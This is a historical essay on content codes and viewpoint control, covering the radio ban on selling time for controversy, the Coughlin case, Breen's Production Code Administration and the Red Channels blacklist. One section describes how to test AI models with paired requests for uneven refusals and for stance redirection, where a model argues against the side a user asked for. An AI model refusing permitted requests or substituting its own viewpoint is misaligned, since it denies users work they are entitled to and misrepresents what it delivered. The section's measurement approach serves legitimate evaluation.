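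The 1989 text left writers a way around its rule on institutions. A writer whose plot needed a corrupt spy agency could invent one, as long as readers could not identify it with a real agency. This protected most adventure stories but excluded direct criticism of the CIA. Outsiders could not easily judge how strictly the office applied any of this because, Nyberg reports, the association refused to publish the detailed editorial guidelines that accompanied the general principles.

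### Radio's ban on selling time for controversy

The 1939 radio code is harder to classify, because it was meant to be fair to all sides. The National Association of Broadcasters (1939), which adopted the code on 11 July, required stations to provide time for controversial public issues but prohibited them from selling it. It gave three reasons. First, stations had a duty to broadcast such discussion whether or not anyone would pay for it. Second, if they sold time to one speaker, they would have to sell it to everyone who could afford it, and would lose control over the balance of their programmes. The third reason, "by far the most important", was that those with the most money would end up controlling a powerful public forum.

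There were two main exceptions. Candidates and the two sides of a ballot measure could buy airtime during a campaign, because they wanted more than stations could afford to give away. A business could also sponsor a regular series of debates if the station controlled the fairness of the debates.

The first big test was Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest whose broadcasts from Detroit attacked Jews and the Roosevelt administration. He bought time on 44 stations, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting (1939). The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) put the cost at $350,000 a year, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *15 Radio Stations Drop Coughlin Talks*. In early October 1939 the NAB's code committee ruled that how best to keep America neutral in the European war was a controversial issue, so nobody could buy time to argue about it. The ruling, printed in *NAB Reports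 1939 Q4* (1939), also recommended that stations examine all scripts on controversial issues in advance.

An NAB spokesman said member stations must not renew Coughlin's contracts, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Members of Radio Body Must Ban Coughlin Under Code Ruling*. Some stations dropped him at once and others waited for their contracts to expire. MacCarthy recounts that he was off the air by mid-September 1940. In a statement quoted in the agency's *N.A.B. Hails Barring of Coughlin by Radio Stations*, the NAB credited the stations' voluntary compliance and said it had made almost no contact with them about the matter.

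The committee's ruling that stopped Coughlin from buying time also stopped Walton Cole, a Unitarian minister who wanted to answer Coughlin's attacks, and J. F. Rutherford of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who had attacked the Catholic Church. A week later the committee refused to sell time to supporters of the Townsend Plan, a proposal for old-age pensions. According to the National Association of Broadcasters' *NAB Reports 1940 Q4* (1940), it made the same decision in 1940 about the America First Committee, which opposed entering the war. This range of speakers is good evidence that the committee was applying a rule about subjects rather than viewpoints. Cole called the ruling eminently fair and said he would continue his recorded talks but keep them non-controversial.

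The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supported the ban. When an executive of WJR, the Detroit station where Coughlin's broadcasts originated, complained of censorship, the ACLU replied that WJR had refused to let Cole answer Coughlin. The ACLU also argued that the new rule put people with and without money on the same footing. According to the Heinl Radio Business Letter (1939), Quincy Howe, who chaired an ACLU affiliate, told a radio audience that the one thing worse than government censorship was "censorship by a small wealthy class".

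The promise of free time had some effect. A committee led by the newspaper editor William Allen White asked all 44 of Coughlin's stations for free time to answer him on 15 October, and at least 15 agreed, including WJR. The others had refused or not yet replied. The *New York Daily News* predicted that stations would give away only the hours nobody wanted.

### How the rule affected unions

The rule hurt unions more than it hurt businesses, because a business could buy time for other purposes and use some of it to influence opinion. *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?*, a 1946 discussion pamphlet from the American Historical Association, reports that critics accused companies that sponsored entertainment of promoting their own side of industrial disputes, while unions could not buy time to present theirs and had to rely on whatever free time stations offered.

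Ford, for instance, sponsored a Sunday evening programme on CBS that included talks by a commentator, W. J. Cameron. *Broadcasting* reported that the NAB decided in 1939 that Cameron was not then taking sides on anything controversial. CBS had also arranged to give opponents equal time if he did take sides. Unions had no equivalent programme. Within six weeks of the code taking effect, the United Rubber Workers had complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed stations, that WJW in Akron would not sell them time.

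Labour was divided on this. Matthew Woll, a vice-president of the American Federation of Labor, praised the code in October 1939 for preventing domination "by force of wealth". The rival Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO) brought the challenge that eventually ended the ban.

In June 1944 the United Automobile Workers, a CIO union, challenged the licence renewal of WHKC in Columbus, Ohio, reportedly one of the first stations to drop Coughlin under the code. The union said that WHKC had unfairly censored its scripts and applied its ban on selling time for controversy strictly to people it disagreed with and loosely, or not at all, to others. According to the National Association of Broadcasters' *NAB reports (Jan-Dec 1944)* (1944), the NAB's president replied that the station had sold time to the local CIO and then refused a particular script.

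The FCC held hearings for more than a week in August, and the evidence showed that WHKC's policy came from the NAB code. The union and the station settled in October. WHKC agreed to sell time for controversial issues as well as give it away, and to let non-profit organisations buy time to recruit members. It also agreed to explain refusals in writing and to keep a fair balance between points of view over weeks and months. The union accepted a statement that the station had never believed its old policy harmed labour.

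On 26 June 1945 the FCC approved the settlement and dismissed the case. In its decision, which the National Association of Broadcasters' *NAB reports (Jan-Dec 1945)* (1945) printed in full, the FCC declared that no station could operate in the public interest under the "extreme principles" of never selling time for controversial issues and letting only charities and certain businesses recruit members. It acknowledged that choosing fairly between speakers was difficult, but did not accept that this justified a blanket ban. The NAB protested that its code was already fair because it made stations offer the time free, but it later revised the code to conform.

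Because the case ended in a settlement, the FCC never decided whether WHKC had favoured speakers it agreed with. The unions' general complaint does not depend on that charge. If free time was as scarce as the unions said, they had no comparable way to reach listeners, while employers could buy as much entertainment as they could afford. In that case, the ban hindered unions more than employers in industrial disputes, which makes it viewpoint control by the standard above. Its drafters probably intended the opposite, since they wrote it to limit the power of money.

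### Measuring viewpoint control in an AI model

An AI company can have a neutral written rule and a model that applies it more strictly to one side, much as the union alleged of WHKC. Testers can check for this by writing pairs of requests that differ only in which side they take, such as one for an essay supporting a higher minimum wage and one for an essay opposing it, and comparing how often the model refuses each side.

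The test measures the total refusal rate, which is the share of all requests that the model refuses, and the gap, which is the difference between the refusal rates for the two sides. In a hypothetical example, testers send a model 100 requests to argue for a policy and 100 to argue against it, then repeat the test a year later.

| | Refused, arguing for | Refused, arguing against | Total refusal rate | Gap between sides |
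|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 30% | 0 points |
| Year two | 20 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 12% | 16 points |

A falling refusal rate does not show that viewpoint control is falling. In year one, the model refused both sides equally often. In year two, it refuses each side less often, but it refuses supporters of the policy five times as often as it refuses opponents. The company could still truthfully announce that refusals had fallen by more than half, and users on both sides would notice the improvement.

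A model's overall refusal rate limits how large the gap in refusals between two sides can be. If a model refuses 12 percent of 200 requests, 100 from each side, it refuses 24, so the gap cannot exceed 24 points even if all the refused requests come from one side. At an overall rate of 1 percent, the largest possible gap is two points. A model that almost never refuses therefore cannot control viewpoint much by refusing.

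A model can also favor one side without refusing requests, through stance redirection. It may accept a request to argue for a policy, then write an essay against it or a balanced survey that the user did not ask for. Suppose that in year two the model redirects 10 of the 80 supporters' requests that it accepts, and none of the opponents'. Including refusals, it has now failed to make the requested argument for 30 of 100 supporters' requests and 4 of 100 opponents' requests, a gap of 26 points. Testers who count only refusals would miss the 10 redirected requests.

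Chance also matters with samples this small. The 16-point gap in year two is too large to attribute to chance, but with 100 requests on each side, testers could easily measure no gap when the real one was ten points. The evidence that the gap grew is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it exists in year two, and testers would need more requests to track such a change.

Testers also have to choose their pairs of requests carefully. If one request is for an essay claiming that vaccines cause autism and the other is for an essay claiming that they don't, a model may refuse the first because the claim is false. A difference between the model's responses is easier to interpret on questions such as the minimum wage, where informed people disagree about values as well as facts.

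### Does every rule have a viewpoint?

One might object that no subject rule is neutral enough to contrast with viewpoint control, because choosing which subjects to restrict already reflects a point of view. A dispute from 1942 supports this. The Cooperative League wanted to buy radio time to promote consumer cooperatives, which are businesses owned by their customers, but NBC refused. In a letter printed in the National Association of Broadcasters' *NAB reports (Jan-Dec 1942)* (1942), Niles Trammell of NBC wrote that the programme was "controversial in nature" so far as it promoted cooperatives over other methods of distribution.

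Trammell also objected that the script broke NBC's rules on disparaging competitors, and said that the network did not sell time to anyone for membership drives. He pointed out that NBC had sold cooperatives time to advertise their products and had given the League itself free airtime.

But privately owned shops were already the normal way to buy food, so a grocery chain only had to advertise its prices and never needed to buy airtime to argue for private ownership. The League could advertise prices too, but it also had to persuade people to change the system, and NBC classed that as controversy. A ban on controversial subjects often favours existing arrangements, because people who are content with them have less need to argue.

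The objection is therefore right that the choice and definition of a subject can favour one side, but rules can differ in how much they do so. The code committee stopped both Coughlin and Cole from buying time for controversy, and Cole would have been much better off under a rule that stopped only Coughlin. The ban rested on the opinion that money should not decide who gets heard, but opponents of that opinion could argue their case on the same terms as its supporters. In a model, paired requests can help measure how much a neutral rule favours one side.

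Viewpoint control is not always wrong, either. The same radio code barred broadcasters from attacking anyone's race or religion. This was viewpoint control, because a speaker could praise Judaism on the air but not attack it. The National Council of Catholic Men praised the rule for its charity. An AI model that will write an appeal against joining a terrorist group, but not one in favour, also allows only one side. Defenders of either rule can cite the harm it prevents, but they cannot claim that it is neutral.

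## How Hollywood's morals code came to restrict political films

The Comics Code restricted political viewpoints from its first version. The film industry's Production Code contained much less about politics, and nobody later added a clause against political films. Yet according to the film-history lecture *Brno Lecture 6*, Ray Norr, the industry's chief lobbyist in Washington, wrote in January 1939 that its self-regulation had "degenerated into political censorship". He thought Joseph Breen's Production Code Administration (PCA) had gone far beyond the moral code the industry wanted.

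A content code can drift in three ways. The people in charge can amend the written rules. Officials can enforce the same rules more or less strictly, or read them to cover new things. The informal advice that officials give alongside the rules, through warnings and suggestions, can also change.

Enforcement and advice differ in what happens to a company that ignores the official. Under the Production Code, a studio that ignored a ruling would not get a certificate for its film, while one that ignored advice would still get a certificate but might lose a foreign market or anger a senator.

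Between 1934 and 1941, Hollywood's code changed in its text, its enforcement and the advice officials gave, becoming stricter in some ways and looser in others. Anyone can find changes to the text by comparing dated versions. Finding changes in enforcement is harder because it requires comparing how officials treated similar films at different times. Changes in advice are the hardest to trace, since most of it is in private letters.

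### How rules and warnings ran together

The Production Code had a few rules with political effects, such as its demand for fair treatment of other nations. An explanatory note, reprinted in *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)*, controlled viewpoint by allowing a film to show one unjust court but not to make the whole court system look unjust. But a film could condemn fascism or take a side in a foreign war without breaking any rule, as long as the PCA considered the film fair.

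The PCA influenced political films mainly through its letters about scripts. Under the June 1934 resolution, it had to point out where a script broke the Code and where it expected somebody to object to the story. The finished film had to satisfy only the Code.

In his letters, Breen ruled on what the Code allowed, predicted what state and foreign censors would cut, and passed on "industry policy", the MPPDA's name for advice against offending powerful interests. Maltby finds that Breen distinguished less and less between these three kinds of comment after 1934. For example, he told Jack Warner that the story of *Each Dawn I Die* was unacceptable under the Code and also "enormously dangerous from the standpoint of political censorship".

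In at least one case, Breen's enforcement drifted beyond the text of the Code. In June 1936 Warner Bros. sent him a treatment for *Black Legion*, about a real secret society in the Midwest that hated Catholics, Jews, black people and Communists, and whose members had just murdered a Catholic man in Michigan. Breen replied that the story was "not acceptable from the point of view of the Production Code", citing "our policy not to approve stories" about racial and religious prejudice. The Code contained no such rule. It barred ridicule of any religion, but a film condemning the Black Legion would not have ridiculed anyone's faith. Breen's policy still had the force of a rule because the studio needed the certificate.

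Breen also rejected *Stevedore*, a story about white people's unfair treatment of black people that included an attempted lynching. He defended this by pointing to *Fury*, a 1936 film that he thought had shown the horror of lynching "without including the racial angle". His policy applied to everyone who wanted to film racial conflict, but it mainly hindered people who wanted to show that racism caused lynchings.

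A studio could not easily tell which of Breen's comments it could ignore. Ignoring even those was risky, because Breen later decided whether the finished film got its certificate. Any appeal went to the MPPDA's board, which represented the companies that industry policy was supposed to protect.

Breen did not think he was exceeding his authority. In June 1938 he compared the PCA to a lawyer advising a client, and wrote that its responsibilities had never been "limited solely to the enforcement of the Code". He argued that a film could make money for one producer while endangering the whole industry. If a foreign government retaliated by shutting out American films, for instance, companies that had no part in the offending film would lose money.

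This is a good reason for a trade association to warn its members, but it can also justify discouraging almost any political film, since most will anger somebody with the power to hurt the industry. Breen even suggested replacing the word "capitalist" with "lunatic" in *Winterset*, to reduce what he saw as a flavour of radical propaganda.

### Two MGM projects about fascism

MGM acquired the film rights to Sinclair Lewis's novel *It Can't Happen Here* (1935), which describes a fascist takeover of the United States. In December 1935 Breen told Louis B. Mayer, the head of the studio, that the project raised a "general industry policy matter", namely whether the industry wanted to sponsor such a picture. On 31 January 1936 he added that most of the world would probably reject the film, and that even American censor boards would pass it only after considerable negotiation.

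MGM dropped the project in February, after spending a reported $200,000. Maltby says this money went to the screen rights, but according to Time it went to preparations in general.

Lewis said Will Hays had banned the film for fear of boycotts abroad, and called the ban "a fantastic exhibition of folly and cowardice", according to the New Zealand Herald's *American Novel* (1936). MGM insisted it had made a business decision because the film would cost too much. Terry Ramsaye, editor of the trade paper *Motion Picture Herald*, thought the decision mattered about as much as a meat company's decision to stop selling a brand of ham.

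The letters that *Brno Lecture 6* quotes support parts of both accounts. Breen strongly discouraged the film, but in the quoted passages he did not cite a broken rule or order MGM to stop. MGM had to weigh the money it had already spent against the probable loss of the German and Italian markets for all its films. Other political films had done poorly at the box office, so MGM had little reason to expect a large profit at home.

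MGM still seemed reluctant three years later, after Warner Bros. had shown that an anti-Nazi film could sell. According to JTA's *Film Company Criticized for Dropping It Can't Happen Here*, the president of Film Audiences for Democracy criticised Mayer for abandoning the production. MGM responded that the public had no interest in "propaganda" films.

*Idiot's Delight* reached the screen only after MGM changed the script to satisfy a foreign government. Robert Sherwood's play, which opened in New York on 24 March 1936 and won a Pulitzer Prize, condemned fascism and included a surprise Italian air attack on Paris. *Movies, Politics, and Censorship* (Black, 1991) cites an internal PCA memo about the play from two days after it opened. By June 1937 the Italian consul in Los Angeles was writing to Breen about it.

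Koppes describes the negotiations in *Regulating the Screen*. Breen demanded many changes to meet the consul's objections, and MGM agreed to most of them. In 1938 Breen took the script to Rome on his holiday and came back with the Italian government's approval. MGM finally refused when the consul wanted a new title, which would have made it harder for audiences to connect the film with the play.

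The film came out in January 1939. Its makers had moved the story to an unnamed Alpine country, and its foreign characters spoke Esperanto, an invented international language. According to TCM's *Idiot's Delight*, the film blames the war on greedy businessmen instead of fascist nations. MGM could make an antiwar film, even one that accused arms manufacturers of causing war, but it could not accuse Italy. This viewpoint control came from negotiations over a foreign market.

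### Films about the war in Spain

When the Spanish Civil War began in July 1936, several studios started planning films about it. *The Spanish Civil War in Hollywood* lists eight guidelines that the Hays Office urged on them. A film could use the war only as a backdrop. It could not use the terms "civil war", "loyalists" or "rebels", identify either side, or name real commanders such as Francisco Franco, who led the revolt. It also had to leave out the German and Italian intervention, put the soldiers in imaginary uniforms and keep the locations vague.

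Nothing in the written Code required all this. Only three American feature films about the war came out before it ended, and Paramount and Twentieth Century-Fox made theirs on low budgets.

The guidelines formally treated both sides alike, and they may have obstructed both. Studios considered and abandoned stories including the siege of the Alcázar, a fortress in Toledo that Franco's supporters held against government forces. A film about the siege could easily have portrayed Franco's supporters as heroes. But the guidelines also kept the German and Italian intervention off the screen, which removed one of the strongest arguments for helping the Spanish government.

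The independent producer Walter Wanger intended *Blockade* (1938) to be sympathetic to Spain's Republican government, according to Koppes, although Wanger publicly denied that it took sides. Koppes writes that Breen reluctantly approved the screenplay because it had no serious Code violations, but insisted that the film identify neither side. Maltby says the PCA approved the film while Breen was on holiday in Europe. Both could be right if Breen handled the script and his staff approved the finished film. The PCA let Henry Fonda's character appeal to the "conscience of the world" because he spoke in general terms.

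The film's opponents recognised the war anyway. The Knights of Columbus, a Catholic men's organisation, attacked *Blockade* as Communist propaganda, and the Legion of Decency warned against it. Cash reported in a newspaper column, *Censorship And Propaganda*, that Boston had banned the film at the insistence of pro-Franco societies. Franco's army threatened to ban all of Wanger's future films, according to TCM.

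During this dispute, on 11 July 1938, Martin Quigley, who had helped create the Production Code, proposed adding a clause to it. The clause would have banned films that advocated or created sympathy for political theories "alien to, and subversive of, American institutions", along with films that used the screen for political controversy. Later versions of the Code contain no such clause. Quigley knew the Code as well as anyone outside the PCA, so his proposal is good evidence that the existing text did not bar these films.

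Wanger had less success with *Personal History*, an adaptation of a memoir by the journalist Vincent Sheean. In the script a reporter discovers Franco's brutality and Hitler's anti-Semitism, and rescues several Jews. Breen dismissed the project as pro-Loyalist, pro-Jewish and anti-Nazi propaganda, and warned Wanger that it would cause him "enormous difficulty". He was objecting to the side the film took as well as to its subject.

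Wanger shelved the script until 1940, then retitled it *Foreign Correspondent* and hired Alfred Hitchcock to direct it as a spy story with most of the politics left out.

### Foreign markets, controversy and Breen's own politics

Breen had three possible reasons for discouraging political films. He wanted to protect foreign sales and keep the industry out of controversy at home, and he had strong political opinions of his own. These reasons usually supported the same advice, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

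The studios cared about foreign sales even without Breen's reminders. Koppes notes that they dismissed their Jewish employees in Germany when Hitler demanded it. Tablet's *When Hollywood Fought Nazis* reports that Mayer privately gave generously to anti-Nazi causes, while MGM was still giving Nazi newspaper editors tours of its studio in June 1939. Doherty told Snopes that fear of alienating the German market was mainstream among Hollywood executives in 1937.

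Hollywood deferred to governments of many kinds, as we would expect if markets were its main concern. The *New York Times* critic Frank Nugent listed examples in a review of *Black Legion*. A studio had destroyed the negative of *The Devil Is a Woman* after Spain complained about its treatment of the Civil Guard. Hollywood had also abandoned *Paths of Glory* to avoid offending France, and shelved *The Forty Days of Musa Dagh* in Turkey's interest.

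The historian Ben Urwand makes the stronger claim that the studios actively collaborated with Nazi officials and that this affected films shown around the world. Harvard Magazine's *Collaboration between Hitler and Hollywood Documented by Harvard's Urwand* (2013) reports that he compares two films about dictators in America. *Gabriel Over the White House* (1933), which portrayed fascism favourably, reached theatres, but *It Can't Happen Here* did not.

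The comparison is only weak evidence of a consistent bias. MGM made *Gabriel* before the PCA existed and when Hitler had only just come to power, and Black cites records of cuts that the Hays Office demanded in it. The talks over *Idiot's Delight* are better evidence that a fascist government could influence a script, though in that case it was Italy's rather than Germany's.

Foreign sales cannot fully explain the restrictions, because Breen also discouraged films about American politics. He rejected *Clown in Congress* because it portrayed national politics unfavourably. He saw nothing "sinister" in rejecting scripts with a villainous senator or dishonest police officials, or scripts that condemned lawyers, doctors or bankers as a class.

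The industry did have reason to worry about politicians. *Brno Lecture 6* cites a trade-paper report from February 1936, the month MGM dropped *It Can't Happen Here*. According to the report, 13 state legislatures were considering 48 measures affecting the industry, most of them hostile, and Congress was considering another 14. Many of the state measures would have taxed theatres, and most of those in Congress concerned block booking.

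Koppes blames Breen's anti-Semitism and anti-communism for much of the PCA's hostility to anti-fascist films. Breen supported Franco, and wanted films that criticised Hitler and Mussolini to acknowledge the dictators' achievements. In December 1937 he told the Jesuit Daniel Lord that he was fighting an attempt to "capture the screen" for Communist propaganda.

That same month, Maltby reports, Breen suggested to contacts in the Vatican that Catholics press foreign governments to ban films containing "Communist propaganda", as well as films about divorce and remarriage, in enough countries to make such films unprofitable. Breen usually warned studios about what foreign censors would do, but here he wanted to influence those censors so that studios would have a commercial reason to avoid films he disliked. The plan is the clearest evidence that his advice was not simply a neutral forecast.

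But people with very different sympathies also made some of Breen's arguments. Breen said that films attacking anti-Semitism could make life worse for Jews by awakening latent prejudice, according to the Lear Center. Some Jewish leaders had the same fear. Rabbi William Fineshriber claimed to have persuaded MGM and the PCA to abandon *It Can't Happen Here* because he thought it unwise to draw attention to Jews and their problems at such a time. Breen's prejudices are a reason to suspect his motives, but his use of this argument does not by itself prove that he was acting on them.

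The commercial explanation fits the two MGM projects best, but it fits *Pastor Hall* badly. In June 1940, as Germany was overrunning France, Breen tried to stop this British film about a minister in a Nazi concentration camp from being distributed in America. He feared people would accuse the industry of "going out of our way to propagandize for the allies". Germany and Italy barred American films that year, and Hollywood came to rely more on income from Britain. Breen may have been following his own politics, or he may have feared Americans who wanted to stay out of the war. He gave way after President Roosevelt's son James arranged to release the film.

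### The antitrust suit and Harmon's memo

In 1938 the industry's policy of avoiding controversy began to create a legal risk. On 20 July the Justice Department sued the major film companies after a two-year investigation. The department mainly wanted to separate film production from theatre ownership, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Film producers face antitrust suit*.

The government also alleged that the major companies used the Code to censor the whole industry. It argued that by discouraging controversial subjects and new kinds of drama, they made it harder for other companies to compete. A small company that could not afford MGM's stars might still attract an audience with a bold political film, but it lost that chance if the companies that owned the leading theatres had agreed not to show such films. Breen had discouraged political films partly to avoid government interference,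 and the government was now making that policy part of its case against the industry.

Earlier that year, Hays had asked his assistant, Francis Harmon, to investigate the limits of the PCA's authority. Harmon's memo is dated 5 July, two weeks before the government sued, so the filing cannot have prompted it. But the companies knew a suit might be coming. Motion Picture Daily (1938) called it "long threatened". The threat probably influenced Harmon, although he was also dealing with complaints about advertising in films and the dispute over *Blockade*.

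Harmon wanted the PCA to carefully separate enforcing the Code, where it could impose penalties, from giving advice, where it could not. If a film on a controversial subject contained nothing indecent or morally objectionable under the Code, Harmon thought the PCA should ask only whether it treated the subject fairly, honestly and without deliberate deception, not whether it was "desirable". Harmon also thought that newsreels, advertising and government films fell outside the PCA's authority.

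Quigley called the changes "an invitation to disaster", but the lawsuit gave the MPPDA a strong reason to make them. According to Flinders University's history of the MPPDA, which draws on the association's files, the MPPDA restricted the PCA's authority in 1939 so that enforcing the Code was clearly separate from giving advice. When Breen reviewed *His Girl Friday* that August, he put his warning about offending newspapermen in a separate letter, which is consistent with the new policy.

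Hays also changed his public position. In 1938 he had warned against propaganda and said that the industry could accept "the soft impeachment" that it made only escapist entertainment. In his annual report of March 1939 he supported "pictures which dramatized present-day social conditions". The writer Margaret Thorp considered the report the industry's official welcome to ideas. But Hays was also answering a lawsuit that accused the industry of excluding them.

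Breen's letters about the story that became *Mr. Smith Goes to Washington* show a similar change. In January 1938 he rejected a manuscript called "The Gentleman from Montana" because it showed lobbyists controlling the Senate, which people might take as "a covert attack on the democratic form of government". A year later Frank Capra submitted a screenplay based on the same material, and Breen called it "a grand yarn" and praised it for emphasising the importance of democracy. Capra's version may have been more patriotic than the first, so the change in policy may not fully explain Breen's different response.

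Warner Bros. tested the PCA more directly with *Confessions of a Nazi Spy*, released in early 1939. It told the story of German spies whom a federal court in New York had recently convicted. Some of the PCA's staff thought the film was unfair to Hitler because it ignored "his unchallenged political and social achievements". Breen admitted that the trial evidence supported its accusations, but he still advised Jack Warner to abandon the film because several countries, and perhaps some American censor boards, would ban it.

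Warner Bros. made *Confessions of a Nazi Spy* (1939) despite warnings that foreign governments might ban it, and several did, at Germany's request. Koppes calls it Hollywood's first explicitly antifascist picture. MGM had dropped *It Can't Happen Here* after similar warnings. By 1939, as Maltby notes, the PCA had become more cautious about objecting to political films, but Warner Bros. was also more willing than MGM to take the risk.

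Under Harmon's fairness test, the PCA could restrict political films only by enforcing the Code's requirement that they treat every nation fairly. Breen took this to mean that a film with evil Nazis should also include some good Germans. In 1941, backed by Hays, he required Twentieth Century-Fox to tone down *Man Hunt* to get a certificate, because the script portrayed all Nazis as brutal and all the British as sympathetic. By then the objection rested on a written rule that the studio could identify, instead of on industry policy, but the studio still had to change the film.

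The lawsuit explains the change in PCA policy better than it explains the number of anti-Nazi films that followed. Harmon's memo and *Confessions* both came before Hollywood lost the German and Italian markets in 1940, so that loss cannot have started the change, but it probably helped produce the larger group of anti-Nazi films released that year, including MGM's *The Mortal Storm*. The Hays Office had discouraged Charlie Chaplin's *The Great Dictator* in 1938, but when Chaplin finished it in 1940, Breen called it "superb entertainment" and asked him only to remove the word "lousy".

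### Changes in the written Code

The text of the Code changed in the same years, but mostly on other subjects. On 20 December 1938 the MPPDA's board confirmed special regulations on crime. Films could not show criminals killing police officers or private guards. They also could not show criminals carrying machine guns, or let the audience hear such guns fired off screen. The resolution ratified interpretations and practices that the industry had already adopted, so in this case enforcement had become stricter before the text did.

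On 1 November 1939 the board amended the profanity rule to permit "damn" and "hell" where a historical scene or a quotation from a literary work required them, which covered Rhett Butler's last line in *Gone with the Wind*. The amendment also made the Code stricter, or at least more specific, by naming dozens of expressions that the PCA would not approve. One was "lousy", which Breen had told Columbia to remove from *His Girl Friday* that summer.

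The amendment sorted words into separate lists. One covered words the PCA would not approve, and another covered words that censors always deleted, such as "bum" and "punk" in England. A further list named ethnic insults that films should omit because they offended audiences, especially abroad. This was much like the distinction between rules and advice that Harmon had asked for, though his memo may not have influenced the wording. Screenwriters could now tell which words Breen would refuse and which only the British would cut.

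### Did the PCA suppress political films or help studios make them?

Koppes argues that the PCA tried to take the substance out of anti-fascist films. He writes that Hollywood would have opposed the Axis powers more strongly and more often without the Hays Office. Black also treats the PCA's work as political censorship. Both also discuss the studios' own caution. Koppes describes conservative studio heads who thought entertainment and social comment were incompatible. Elsewhere, Black begins his explanation of why the industry avoided serious films by noting that its films were corporate products.

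Maltby considers the Code an instrument of policies the industry had already agreed on, and describes its enforcement as a real negotiation. The film historian Lea Jacobs argues that offensive ideas could survive under the Code "at the price of an instability of meaning", so a studio could keep an idea by making it ambiguous. The historian Leonard Leff goes further, arguing that Breen helped studios make controversial films, including films about social problems.

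*Black Legion* supports this view. The day after Breen rejected the treatment, he or his staff met the producer, Robert Lord, and they agreed that Lord would write a new one, as strong as he wished, to test what the PCA could accept. The film came out about six months later. Nugent praised it as "editorial cinema at its best", and the National Board of Review named it one of the best pictures of 1937.

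But the finished film left out the society's hatred of Jews and Catholics, which Warner Bros. had planned to emphasise. *Brno Lecture 6* does not settle whether the studio cut this because of pressure from Jewish organisations or for commercial reasons. Breen had objected to this material in his first letter, so he probably influenced the decision too.

The bargain that Jacobs describes also works better for sex than for politics. In *Camille* (1936), viewers could not be certain when the heroine's affairs took place, but adults could guess and so lost little of the story. Political films are often meant to persuade people who do not already agree, or to show them who is responsible for something. Viewers who had followed the war in Spain could understand *Blockade*, but the people Wanger most needed to persuade may have seen only a spy melodrama.

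To settle the dispute, historians would need to know what the studios would have made without the PCA. They could take a large sample of political scripts from 1934 to 1941 and record what the PCA objected to, whether it cited the Code, and what the studio changed. They could then compare these records with what the studio's executives wrote to each other before Breen's letter arrived. If the executives already planned to drop the politics, the PCA had little effect. If they wanted to keep the politics and gave way only when Breen threatened to withhold a certificate, Koppes is right.

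Even that study would miss ideas that writers never proposed because they expected a refusal. In February 1937 Breen told Hays that he could find no plans for more pictures like *Black Legion* and *Fury*, which dealt with major social questions. Writers may have been afraid to suggest such pictures, or studios may have thought they would not sell.

The evidence on ticket sales is mixed. Some theatre owners liked *Black Legion*, but others reported that it did not draw well, often because people expected violence. *The Great Dictator* made a large profit. Maltby may be right that audiences for unconventional films were too small to interest the studios, but this does not show that every anti-fascist film would have failed.

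Maltby explains the PCA's powers and the studios' motives better than Koppes does. Breen could not order a company to abandon a script, and *Confessions of a Nazi Spy* shows that a determined studio could reject his advice. Koppes is more convincing about the PCA's effect on films about European fascism, which repeatedly lost the names, nationalities and arguments that gave them a political meaning. His claim that Hollywood would have made more of these films without the Hays Office is most plausible for Wanger, who kept trying to make them, and least plausible for MGM, which had its own reasons to avoid them.

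## Pressure from sponsors, campaigners, business partners and lawsuits

In American broadcasting around 1950, twenty or thirty telephone calls could get an actress fired, even without a written code or a studio-funded office like those Joseph Breen had in film. The callers were trying to influence the sponsors, the advertisers that paid for programmes and often controlled casting.

### Why a few complaints can outweigh many contented customers

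The Philadelphia boycott of 1934 involved a whole archdiocese, but a much smaller group can also push a company to restrict its content, even beyond what its customers want. People who object strongly to something will write, telephone and threaten, while people who mildly like it do nothing. Dropping one actor or scene costs the company little, and if it avoids the actor from the start, customers never find out what they missed.

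For example, suppose a food company sponsors a television comedy, and a group objects to one of the actresses. The company thinks there is a 5 percent chance that keeping her will lead to a boycott costing $1 million in profit, so the expected cost of keeping her is $50,000. Dropping her costs $10,000 to settle her contract and $5,000 in lost sales to annoyed viewers. The company expects to save money by dropping her, even though it thinks a boycott is very unlikely.

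Now suppose that she has not been hired yet, and that finding an equally good actress costs only $500.

| | Expected cost of using her | Cost of avoiding her | Avoiding her pays if the chance of a boycott is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| After hiring | $50,000 | $15,000 | 1.5% |
| Before hiring | $50,000 | $500 | 0.05% |

Before hiring, a one-in-two-thousand chance of a boycott is enough to rule her out.

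None of this depends on what most viewers want. If two million viewers would each pay five cents to keep her and 300 objectors would each pay $20 to have her removed, keeping her is worth $100,000 to the viewers and removing her is worth $6,000 to the objectors. But viewers with only five cents at stake don't write letters, and the company doesn't charge them for the programme, so it receives almost none of that $100,000.

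The company may also be wrong about its own interests, because each decision looks cheap on its own. Dropping 150 people one at a time at $15,000 each costs $2.25 million, more than the boycott would have cost.

### Red Channels and the sponsors

On 22 June 1950 the publishers of *Counterattack*, an anti-Communist newsletter run by three former FBI agents, published a booklet called *Red Channels*. It named 151 people in radio and television and listed the Communist or supposedly Communist-run organisations that each person was "reported as" having supported. One of the publishers said they had never vouched for the facts, only reported them from public records. Three days after the booklet appeared, North Korea invaded the South.

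*The Judges and the Judged* (Miller, 1952), an investigation for the ACLU, describes how Jean Muir lost her part as the mother in General Foods' television comedy *The Aldrich Family*. She was due to start on Sunday 27 August. The day before, one of the publishers of *Red Channels* rang two or three people. One of them, Hester McCullough of Greenwich, Connecticut, then rang perhaps twenty or thirty more, as well as the network and the advertising agency. Sunday's programme did not go out. General Foods replaced Muir and paid her for her full contract, more than $10,000.

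An NBC official estimated that the network received twenty to thirty complaints. A General Foods spokesman later remembered about two hundred calls, but another person at the company thought the number was closer to twenty.

General Foods said it avoided "controversial" people and subjects because they could antagonise "sizable groups of customers". Judging by its own figures, the group antagonised in this case was probably small. The company received 3,300 letters against firing people on untested charges and 2,065 against taking Muir back. Campaigners had prompted letters on both sides, but those the company considered spontaneous were three to one against the firing. In a national poll that General Foods commissioned in October, fewer than 40 percent of people had heard of the affair, and fewer than 3 percent of those could connect it with General Foods or with Jell-O, the product the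 programme advertised.

The letters and the poll came after the company had given in, so they can't show what would have happened if it had kept her. They are still good evidence that most customers were not demanding her removal.

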